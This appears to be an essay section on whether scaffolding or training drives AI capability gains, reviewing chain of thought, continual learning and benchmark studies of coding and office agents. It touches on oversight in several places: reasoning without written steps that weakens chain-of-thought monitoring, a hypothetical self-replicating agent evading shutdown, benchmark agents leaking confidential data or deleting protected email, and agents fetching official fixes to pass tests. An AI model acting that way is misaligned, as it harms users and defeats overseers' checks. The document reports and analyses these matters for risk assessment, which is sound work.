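Many scaffolds contain this kind of human knowledge. A scaffold that splits a software project among a "manager", an "architect" and a "tester" encodes its programmer's ideas about how people work together. Sutton's pattern suggests that such a scaffold will help today's model, help the next one less, and eventually limit a better model by making it follow a worse plan than it would have chosen. METR's experience fits this pattern. Its long effort to improve its scaffolds achieved little compared with waiting six months for new models.

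Sutton's argument favours search as well as learning. His leading example is the chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, which relied on massive search with special hardware and software and used little learning. A scaffold that samples thousands of answers and keeps those that pass a test also searches, and it improves with more computing. The bitter lesson therefore favours simple scaffolds that use a lot of computing over ones full of hand-written procedure.

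Sutton's lesson is also about the long run. He concedes that built-in knowledge always helps at first, and the scaffolding thesis requires only a temporary gain on one existing model. An attacker could use a scaffold even if it would be obsolete in a year.

### How scaffolds end up in the weights

Companies often take a technique that began as a scaffold and train it into the model. Chain of thought is the clearest case. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave models eight worked examples, with the intermediate steps written out, before each school mathematics problem. This raised the score of PaLM, Google's largest model, from about 18% to about 57% without changing its weights. Models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters gained nothing from the same prompt.

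Companies then trained models to reason this way without being prompted to. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the text of the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model of this kind, in September 2024. It solved 74% of the problems on a hard American mathematics exam, while GPT-4o, an earlier model that could also write out its steps, solved 12%.

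Memory and tool use have also become part of training. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), explain that the company trains its models to reason privately before each reply or tool call. The models keep that reasoning in their history, which is compacted when it grows too long. OpenAI's products work the same way. Programmers once added compaction to finished models, but these models are now trained with it.

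Models are also trained to use ordinary office software. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel (*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*).

Models may even be starting to do, within a single pass of the network, some of the reasoning that once required a written chain of thought. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper about overseeing models by reading their reasoning, stated that language models could do sophisticated multi-step reasoning only when they wrote it out. Sixteen months later, in an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning without written steps improves as the pretrained model's *perplexity*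 falls.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* tokens it equals exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover from December 2026, collects evidence for the same strong correlation. This is good evidence for the training thesis, because a scaffold can contribute very little to a test that forbids even written reasoning. Wang and colleagues also found that some architectural changes help.

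Absorption also supports the training thesis because the larger and more lasting gains came from training. Leading models, for example, no longer need eight worked examples to reason. A scaffold may work well only because a company trained the model to use it, so an outsider who copies the scaffold onto a different model may not get the same result.

But the gain first appeared with a scaffold. Wei and colleagues used a prompt to get step-by-step reasoning from a model that Google had already finished training, more than two years before o1. During that time, anyone with access to a large enough model could use the same prompt. If some dangerous ability followed the same course, a crude version of it would appear under a scaffold before any company trained it in. Whether the crude version would be dangerous depends on the ability. In this case, the prompt raised the model's score on school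 mathematics from 18% to 57%, which is short of what o1 could do.

### Learning from experience

Some writers think that current language models lack something more basic than any particular skill, most often *continual learning*, the ability to keep improving from experience after training has ended. A person who starts a job is usually much more useful six months later. A frozen model can reread its notes, but its weights don't change as it works.

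Patel (2025) based his case in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* partly on his own attempts to use the models. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to help produce his podcast, and found it hard to get humanlike work out of the models. He blamed "fundamental capabilities these models lack", not timid management at the firms that could use them. The news site Transformer reported in *Teaching AI to learn* that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him about continual learning.

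By December 2025 Patel was basing an argument on how the companies train their models. He reasoned that if models will soon learn on the job, it is pointless to spend so much on teaching them Excel beforehand, and if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close. He defines AGI as the ability to automate about 95% of knowledge work. His example was a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that training an image classifier for this would be easy. Patel replied that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their job, and these parts differ from one laboratory to the next.

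Patel also quoted Beren Millidge, who had compared scaffolded models to computers in 2023. Millidge now compared buying examples from experts to building the expert systems of an earlier era, when programmers wrote specialists' knowledge directly into code. He took the need for so much effort as a sign that the models still lacked "the critical core of learning".

The argument from spending is weaker than it looks. A company might train a model on Excel because customers will pay for it this year, whatever the company expects of later models. Teaching a common skill once is also cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one firm.

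Lambert answered as a believer in scaffolds would, calling continual learning, as Patel presents it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thought a model could easily suggest how to format his next post if it had all his earlier ones, tagged by topic and performance. He expected better context management in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem might not be as difficult as it seems. According to Transformer, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Neither remark is evidence for scaffolds in particular, since Anthropic could also solve the problem by changing how it trains its models.

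Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to replace the language model architecture. His alternative, JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), compresses its input into a more abstract state that leaves out unnecessary detail, rather than predicting each word or pixel. LeCun expects such systems to learn more effectively than even the largest language model could, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The same article notes that language models have had to build complex representations of language to predict the next token as well as they do. If LeCun is right, neither scaffolds nor more training of the present kind will be enough.

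### The linear algebra test

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that notes cannot replace learning. In a debate with readers of his 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he proposed a thought experiment. Someone trains a language model on data without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then puts linear algebra textbooks in the context window and asks the model to go beyond them. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model will fail.

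Concepts in linear algebra build on one another. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and matrix multiplication. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many of these concepts it can build up in a single pass. After each pass, it produces one token and starts again with the same weights. It can use the text it has already written, but Byrnes thinks that text will be as unintelligible to it as the textbook was.

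A human student would also find the first page baffling, but the student's brain changes over weeks of study. Byrnes concludes that a language model's understanding "has to be in the weights, not the context window". He accepts that, given enough text, a model can in principle do anything, because it can simulate a Turing machine without understanding what the machine is doing. He considers this possibility trivial and unrealistic, which is a fair comment on theorems like Schuurmans's.

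Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes cites as indirect evidence that companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and that models do worse on private codebases full of interconnected details that appear nowhere on the internet.

One reader agreed that current models would fail the test but doubted that all future models would. The reader suggested that a model could write an explanation of matrices suited to its own early layers, so that later passes could take in the idea quickly, and that reinforcement learning could reward explanations that work. Byrnes answered that no text could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model that had never seen any linear algebra.

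That seems too strong as a general rule about new concepts. A model can replace an unfamiliar term with a definition in familiar words, such as "a grid of numbers" for "matrix". But these definitions grow quickly. If each concept rests on three simpler ones, an idea two levels up expands into nine familiar pieces, and one ten levels up into 59,049. Notes could therefore work well for ideas a few levels up but become useless at higher levels, and the limit would depend on how many levels a model can handle in one pass.

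Engineers may be able to raise that number. Raschka's article describes looped transformers, which run their working through the same layers several times before producing a token, so they can perform more sequential steps without more weights. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly built this way, according to draganover. But a company has to train such a model, so this would be another gain from training.

Some methods can also turn text into weights with little computation. Another reader pointed Byrnes to February 2026 work by the company Sakana, which trained a network to read a document and immediately generate a small set of extra weights for a language model. Byrnes did not count this as real continual learning. It isn't scaffolding either, because it changes the weights, but an outsider might one day use it almost as easily as a scaffold.

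For catastrophic risk, the more damaging reply is that a dangerous project may need few new concepts. The reader who defended notes argued that AI research has plenty of easy improvements left, and that statistics, deep learning and performance engineering already provide the ideas it needs. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in graph theory. Textbooks had long covered that field's basic concepts, so a model could still do remarkable work even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra. Much the same may be true of breaking into computers.

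### What "qualitatively new" could mean

Byrnes's objection concerns a real difference in mechanism, since a system's weights either change with experience or stay fixed. But that difference need not create an equally sharp boundary in what systems can do. Patel himself expects continual learning to arrive gradually, as learning from examples in a prompt has done since GPT-3. In 2025 he thought reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

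Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued over an intermediate case, a model that learns on the job but needs 100 times as much repetition as a person. One thought such a model would cause a crisis well before it matched human learners. Another called it unworkable because somebody would have to demonstrate a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five to ten. Both could be right about different kinds of work. A thousand repetitions would exhaust a human teacher, but they might be easy to provide if a program runs the tests and reports the failures.

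Long tasks make it even harder to separate what scaffolding adds from what training adds. A scaffold that catches errors can take a 100-step task from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, and so can training that prevents them. In both cases, a steady improvement on each step looks like a new ability to someone who sees only the final result.

The sharpest thresholds may lie outside the model. Suppose each copy of a self-replicating agent earns enough, before somebody shuts it down, to start 0.98 new copies on average. A thousand copies would dwindle to about 130 after a hundred generations. If each copy started 1.02 new copies instead, the population would grow to more than 7,000. A difference of about 4% therefore determines whether the population dies out or keeps growing. A cheap scaffold that made the copies slightly better at earning money would be decisive for a model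 at 0.98 but almost irrelevant for a model at 0.2.

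## Experiments that keep the model and change the scaffold

The most direct way to measure what a scaffold adds is to run the same frozen model on the same tasks with two different scaffolds. Researchers published many such comparisons in 2026, mostly on coding, and their results seem to conflict. Changing the scaffold barely changes the score in some comparisons, but in others it takes a model from solving almost none of the tasks to solving most of them.

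Some of the confusion is noise. Models choose their words partly at random, so an agent that tries the same task twice under identical conditions may succeed once and fail once. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared this noise with the effect of switching scaffolds. It tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the bug-fixing test, under three scaffolds that programmers use every day: Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool runs commands. It also repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating the run, while switching the model changed 26%.

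A single comparison can therefore mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on about 445 easier tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. When the two runs were combined, no difference between scaffolds was significant. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with only 45 tasks would detect a true gap of 13 points about half the time. Several of the experiments below used 50 to 80 tasks, so gaps of a few points in them are weak evidence that one scaffold is better than another.

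### Complete scaffolds on coding tasks

METR usually measures time horizons with two scaffolds of its own. One is a plain ReAct loop. The other, Triframe, calls the model several times before every action. One call suggests a strategy, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one. Sceptics expected commercial products, which companies have tuned for their own models, to do better. In February 2026 METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5.

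To see whether the differences were real, METR resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the resamples, which is no better than chance. Codex came out ahead in 14.5%, so it probably did slightly worse, though not significantly. METR also worried that Claude Code might need more than the 8 million tokens allowed, but quadrupling the limit barely changed the result.

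The comparison has other limits. METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a related model that might use the Codex scaffold better, though it doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon. Even a doubling would be a large gain, so the experiment rules out a dramatic advantage for Codex but not a moderate one. The products are also designed to be used with a human present, and under Codex, GPT-5 ended many runs by offering further help to a nonexistent user.

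Results from other coding tests were similar to METR's. On Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, the scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The scores were this close even though Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Removing either Claude Code's file-editing tools or its command line changed the number of hard tasks Claude Opus 5 solved by at most one. Without the editing tools, a model can still edit files by running commands, and it seems to do almost as well.

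In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a set of 53 tasks on the software that runs AI models for customers, the mini-SWE-agent scaffold scored 75.5% with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, while the companies' own scaffolds scored 73.6% and 69.8% respectively. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three scaffolds on 642 tasks, using three models. For two of the models, the only significant difference between scaffolds was 1.7 points. The third, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one of the scaffolds. Scaffolds also had a small effect in *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents arrange scattered information into a hierarchy instead of fixing bugs. Their average effect was under one point, while the models' averages differed by as much as 27.2 points.

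Changing the scaffold can have little effect on a model's average score because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared each company's own scaffold with deepagents, an open-source scaffold that works with any model, on 80 tasks from a private collection designed to keep the answers out of the models' training data. Anthropic's scaffold scored 1.25 points lower than deepagents with Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's scored 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5. The Opus average combined a 9-point loss on the 61 tasks from real code repositories with a 23.7-point gain on the 19 programming-contest problems.

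This is only a hint that scaffolds suit some kinds of work better than others. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, and the interval for the contest problems runs from 2.6 to 44.7 points. The sample was also unusual because it included 24 tasks chosen for the disagreement between Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems in an earlier round. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem under both scaffolds, so its results could not show the same split.

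Scaffolds differ much more in token use than in pass rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models under the open-source scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds. But with Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task, roughly 40 times as many as Goose, which used about 28,000.

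That ratio may partly reflect differences in how scaffolds count tokens, because Vats and Golev relied on each scaffold's own counts. Arjmandi withdrew an earlier set of cost figures after discovering that the study's software had counted stored text twice for one scaffold. Liu and Han, who applied a single price list to each model, found that the most expensive scaffold cost up to four times as much as the cheapest for one model and under 10% more for another. Even a fourfold saving could matter to someone with a small budget and a reliable verifier, who could spend the difference on more attempts.

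These comparisons also help test whether years of tinkering with a scaffold will steadily add ability. Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues of 35 consecutive releases of one coding scaffold. With the model fixed, the later releases did not score significantly higher than the earlier ones, and they used nearly twice as many tokens.

### Science tasks

Scaffolds might help more with tasks other than coding. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They used a framework called Corral to run GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, from setting up a molecular simulation to identifying the metal ions in an unknown solution.

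To separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, they first gave each model a quiz on every area. They estimated its ability from the answers with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = σ(*a*ᵢ(*θ*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ))

Here *θ*ⱼ is the ability of model *j*, *b*ᵢ is the difficulty of question *i*, and *a*ᵢ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A second statistical model then used these abilities, the task and the scaffold to predict success in the agent runs. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that this second model explained, the task and its breadth for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

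It is easy to read too much into the last figure, because Ríos-García and colleagues tested only two scaffolds, both very simple. One was ReAct, and the other was a similar loop in which the model requests tools in a structured format instead of in running text. Both gave the model the same tools and the same kind of history, and neither added a verifier, subagents or a separate planning stage.

The scaffold's share of variance also depends on which models and scaffolds are tested. The models ranged from one that OpenAI released in 2024 to one that Anthropic released in September 2025, a long time in this field, while the two loops were very similar. Adding a third scaffold with no tools would have raised the scaffold's share considerably, even with the same models. So the 1.5% shows that two simple loops are nearly interchangeable, but it is little evidence of what a more ambitious scaffold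 could do.

In a second, more informative Corral experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues inserted the opening steps of an earlier successful run into the model's history before a new attempt. A real scaffold could not normally give this much help, because it would need to have the correct opening steps already. On procedural work, such as building a machine-learning pipeline, one or two correct steps were enough to raise the success rate.

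Giving the model the early steps of a solution did not help when it had to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra or identify unknown ions. Its success rate on these tasks rose only when it received all but the last step or two. Each stage requires a fresh judgement about the evidence, which the earlier steps do not supply. According to the training thesis, a scaffold cannot provide this kind of judgement.

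Ríos-García and colleagues' evidence is too limited to support their conclusion that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the models' scientific reasoning. They tried only one form of help. They did not build, for example, a scaffold that required the model to run a test that could disprove an identification before the identification was accepted. The newest model they tested is also more than a year old.

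### Where the scaffold makes an enormous difference

The most striking result in the other direction comes from *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, April 2026), which tested six models on office work in working imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. The models ran under OpenClaw, a general-purpose open-source scaffold. They completed between 0% and 8% of the ordinary tasks without further help, and between 39% and 63% after two additions.

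Both additions were plain text. One was a set of skills documents that listed the commands for each service and explained how to use them. The other was a page of ten rules, such as processing every item on a list and not just the first few.

The transcripts show why the models did so badly without help. Depending on the model, the agent gave up within three steps in 39% to 65% of the unassisted runs. Agents also tried commands that did not exist, which produced over a thousand errors. Li and colleagues call the low scores an "information floor", meaning that the models lacked instructions rather than ability. Their comparison with another scaffold supports this. Under Codex, which has more tool definitions built in, GPT-5.4 completed 30% of the tasks without the documents, compared with 1% under OpenClaw. Once the models had both additions, scores under OpenClaw and the companies' own scaffolds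 were within 6 points of each other.

The gain is probably somewhat inflated. Li and colleagues wrote the ten rules after studying 1,200 earlier runs on the same benchmark, and they say the improvement is an upper bound for new tasks.

The additions made the agents more dangerous as well as more useful. Of the 44 tasks, 24 gave the agent a chance to do harm, such as sending confidential figures to an outsider or deleting protected email. Without the additions, the models took an unsafe action in only 0% to 4% of runs on these tasks, mainly because they could hardly do anything. With the additions, the rate was 7% to 23% under OpenClaw and reached 33% for one model under Google's own scaffold. Where Li and colleagues tested the two additions separately, the skills documents increased unsafe actions and the rules partly offset the increase.

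An equally large jump on software tasks had a more mundane cause. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, collected 350 real software issues in eight programming languages. With the model GLM 5.1, OpenClaw solved 19.3% of them when connected to the benchmark in the simplest way and 71.2% with a proper connection. (Liu and Han quote 19.1% and 73.4%, from an earlier version of the paper.)

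In the simple version, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a file format that specifies which lines to remove and add. One wrong line number can make a patch useless, and 69.1% of the patches could not be applied to the code. In the proper version, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's software produced the patch, which cut such failures to under 1.5%. Among tasks where the patch could be applied, the model solved about 62% in the simple version and about 72% in the proper one. Most of the 52-point jump therefore came from producing patches that could be applied.

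Memory can matter almost as much. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with deliberately small context windows. The control scaffold kept the full history and stopped when the window was full. The improved scaffold shortened old tool results as the window filled, told the model when it was repeating a failed command, and fixed a few common mistakes in commands.

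On SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, the improved version solved 72 of 316 tasks and the control solved 31. On SWE-bench Verified, the improved version solved 72 of 169 and the control solved 43. But Lewis had limited the context window to 20,480 tokens for the Verified tasks and had chosen Pro tasks that require a lot of reading. With a 262,144-token window, more than ten times as large, the two versions solved similar numbers of tasks on both benchmarks. The experiment also tested the improvements together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the shortened history alone.

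In all three experiments, the weaker scaffold lacked something basic that the model needed: the commands for its tools, a workable way to submit its edits, or room to remember what it had done. (Much of the argument over ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, is also about memory.) When two scaffolds provide these things, the difference in performance is usually small. The coding comparisons fit this explanation well. For instance, Vats and Golev gave their three scaffolds nearly the same instructions and the same four written procedures, and the pass rates were close.

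A low score under a poor scaffold is weak evidence that a model is harmless, which partly supports the scaffolding thesis. But ordinary coding agents already supply tools, a managed history and a reliable way to edit files, so another jump of this size would require finding something important that these agents still lack. Such gaps are most likely in specialised work that few people have written scaffolds for.

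Extra information can also raise a score by giving away the answer. When Liu and Han first ran their tests with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs downloaded the official fix from GitHub, so they discarded those runs and cut off web access. Zheng and colleagues found future fixes in the stored history of some of their test repositories. After they removed those fixes, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points.

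### Gaps that the pattern doesn't explain

The claim that adequate scaffolds perform alike is circular if "adequate" just means scoring well. The explanation has to account for cases where both scaffolds look complete on paper but score differently.

In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues ran seven complete scaffolds three times each with three models, all properly connected, and still found gaps of 10 to 24 points between scaffolds. Much of the spread comes from GenericAgent, which scored lowest with every model, and from a version of it that had been improved automatically on the test tasks themselves.

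| Model | Range over all seven scaffolds | Range without GenericAgent and its improved version |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9–73.1% | 68.7–73.1% |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5–62.8% | 52.5–62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5–81.7% | 76.1–81.7% |

GenericAgent's designers built it to save tokens, and it was the cheapest scaffold with all three models. It may do worse because it shows the model less information, which would fit the pattern, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this. Even with GenericAgent excluded, a gap of about 10 points remains for Qwen 3.6-flash.

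The gap was larger on the GAIA benchmark. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models under three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each and predictions registered in advance. The first scaffold was ReAct, the second had the model act as planner, actor and rater in turn, and the third had it write a complete plan before using any tools. On the Level 2 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the second scaffold.

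That 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's interface, which affected the two planning scaffolds most. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. A more serious problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. With ReAct, the model had to operate a web browser itself, while the other two scaffolds gave it a search tool and a text editor. Starace therefore treats only the comparison between the two planning scaffolds as a clean test of structure. For Opus, these two performed almost equally well, with the odds of a correct answer about 3.3 and 3.6 times those with ReAct.

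Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to control costs. The planning stages may have partly made up for the missing reasoning, in which case the gap would be smaller with reasoning on.

Some differences between scaffolds remain in the clean comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75% on Level 2 with the planner, actor and rater and 86% with the plan-first design, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. But Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest Anthropic model, scored only 23% on Level 1 with the plan-first design, clearly below its score with either alternative. Weak models may write poor plans when they have to plan before looking anything up.

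Several coding results also show that a scaffold's effect depends on the model. *ANCHOR* (2026) tests how well coding agents follow layered instructions. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% under OpenCode and 30.8% under Cline, another open-source scaffold, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-3.5-Flash scored 10.5 and 14.1 points higher under Cline than under OpenCode. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), Codex was the best scaffold for two open models and OpenCode was the best for two others.

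Liu and Han traced one mismatch to a likely cause. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. The model sometimes wrote responses longer than the limit. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 34 OpenCode runs ended there, nearly all in failure. Raising the limit seemed to help, though the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. Here too, the scaffold withheld something, but nobody could have seen this from a list of features. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode instead scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, and nobody has explained why. On the larger set of tasks, the same two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart.

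Training can also create mismatches between a model and a scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on examples from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. The models lost far less without that fine-tuning. Training can therefore cause a large gap between scaffolds, even though the weights stay frozen during the comparison.

Other gaps are harder to explain. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.25% of an 80-task version of *Claw-SWE-Bench* with the scaffold SWE-agent and 58.75% with mini-SWE-agent, but the two scaffolds were only 3 points apart on SWE-bench Lite. A time limit may be the reason, because mini-SWE-agent stopped any command after 30 seconds in the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* experiment. Such a limit would hurt most in languages that compile slowly, and only 10 of the 80 tasks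 are in Python. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), GPT-5 passed 34% of tasks under a minimal scaffold and 45% under OpenHands.

*SWE-Doctor* (2026) is the exception that most favours the scaffolding thesis, because its new idea beat scaffolds that already worked. SWE-Doctor writes tests that reproduce a bug, watches the program as it fails, and gives the model the resulting diagnosis. It solved 59.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Pro, averaged over several models, compared with 50.5% and 51.4% for two minimal scaffolds. It cost $0.64 per issue, compared with $0.52 and $0.40. This roughly fits the reliability argument, since the scaffold gives the model a better check on its own work. The gain was 8 or 9 points, on work where a program can run the check in seconds.

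The pattern therefore explains jumps of 40 or 50 points better than jumps of 10 or 15. Complete scaffolds can differ by 10 or 15 points, and which one scores higher often depends on the model. These experiments compared scaffolds that people happened to have built. None searched hard for the best possible scaffold for one model or allowed thousands of attempts at each task.

### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

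If stronger models need less from a scaffold, outsiders will have less to gain from each new generation. In November 2026 the blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, looked for this effect in data from the finance software company Ramp. Ramp had run coding models both in their makers' own scaffolds and in a generic one whose only tool was a command line. These were the three largest and three smallest losses among the 13 models that micjm analysed, with each model's score on a general index of intelligence from the testing company Artificial Analysis:

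| Model | Intelligence index | Own scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Stronger models tended to lose less, but the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051), and intelligence explained only about 30% of the variation. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. How each company trained its model to use the company's own scaffold may matter as much as the model's capability.

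Older results also suggest that scaffolding makes less difference for stronger models. Starace cites a gap of about 29 points between low and high elicitation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. For its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% with Anthropic's own scaffold, a gap of about 11 points. For the later Gemini 3 Pro, the scores are 74.2% and 76.2%, a gap of 2 points. However, the testing conditions were not identical, and any scaffold has less room to help as scores approach the top of a benchmark. In *InfoOrgBench*, the two models most sensitive to the scaffold, Claude Haiku 4.5 and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, were also the two weakest on one of its main groups of tasks.

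Starace had also predicted that the gap between scaffolds would shrink as models improved, but this did not hold on the harder GAIA questions. With the faulty runs excluded, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on Level 1 fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. The difference in tools makes these figures hard to interpret, but a plausible explanation is that a strong model can finish an easy task under almost any scaffold, while on a hard task it may be the only model capable of using the extra help. The tasks that matter for catastrophic risk are hard even for the strongest models, so a shrinking gap on routine coding benchmarks is limited reassurance.

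## One benchmark in detail: ARC-AGI-3 under weak and strong scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, shows more clearly than most benchmarks how much performance on a hard task can depend on the scaffold. Researchers have run several generations of models on it, sometimes with almost no scaffold and sometimes inside a full coding agent. The scores range from well under 1% to 100%.

### The games and the score

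The ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. Its report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on any square. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work them out by trying things. In the game LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol and must turn it to match a target by touching a marker, then finish before running out of energy. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

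Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and deliberately easier. Another 55 are "semi-private", for testing companies' models, and the last 55 are reserved for a competition.

The score measures how efficiently a system learns each game. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions (roughly the median among people who finished it) and the system takes *a*, the level scores

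min((*h*/*a*)², 1.15)

An unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. A cap stops fast play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones.

Squaring exaggerates differences between systems. A system that finishes every level scores 25% if it takes twice as many actions as a human, and 1% if it takes ten times as many. A rise from 25% to 100% could therefore mean that a system halved its actions without solving any more levels.

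### What the official scaffold threw away

The official scaffold is deliberately minimal. It has no tools, and its prompt says little more than that the model is playing a game and should win. With this scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and attributed the failures to the models themselves. In one game, Opus 4.7 noticed within six moves that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target pattern. GPT-5.5 mistook LS20 for the arcade game Breakout. Both models sometimes finished a level without learning anything that helped on the next.

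In July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI reviewed the model's attempts and found another cause. The model reasons privately before each action, and the scaffold deleted this reasoning once the model had acted. On the next move the model could see its past actions and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work the game out again.

The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the history could hold at most about 42 boards. By comparison, the human baseline for the longest public level is 578 actions.

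OpenAI changed two settings, keeping the model's private reasoning in the history and using compaction instead of deleting old messages. Its models are trained with both. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

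OpenAI gave a single score for the two changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. But extra computation can't explain the gain, because the model produced only a sixth as many output tokens as before.

### GPT-6 Astra under two scaffolds

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared the standard scaffold with a "provider" scaffold, which retains reasoning and compacts the history. ARC Prize ran both on the semi-private games at six settings for how much the model reasons:

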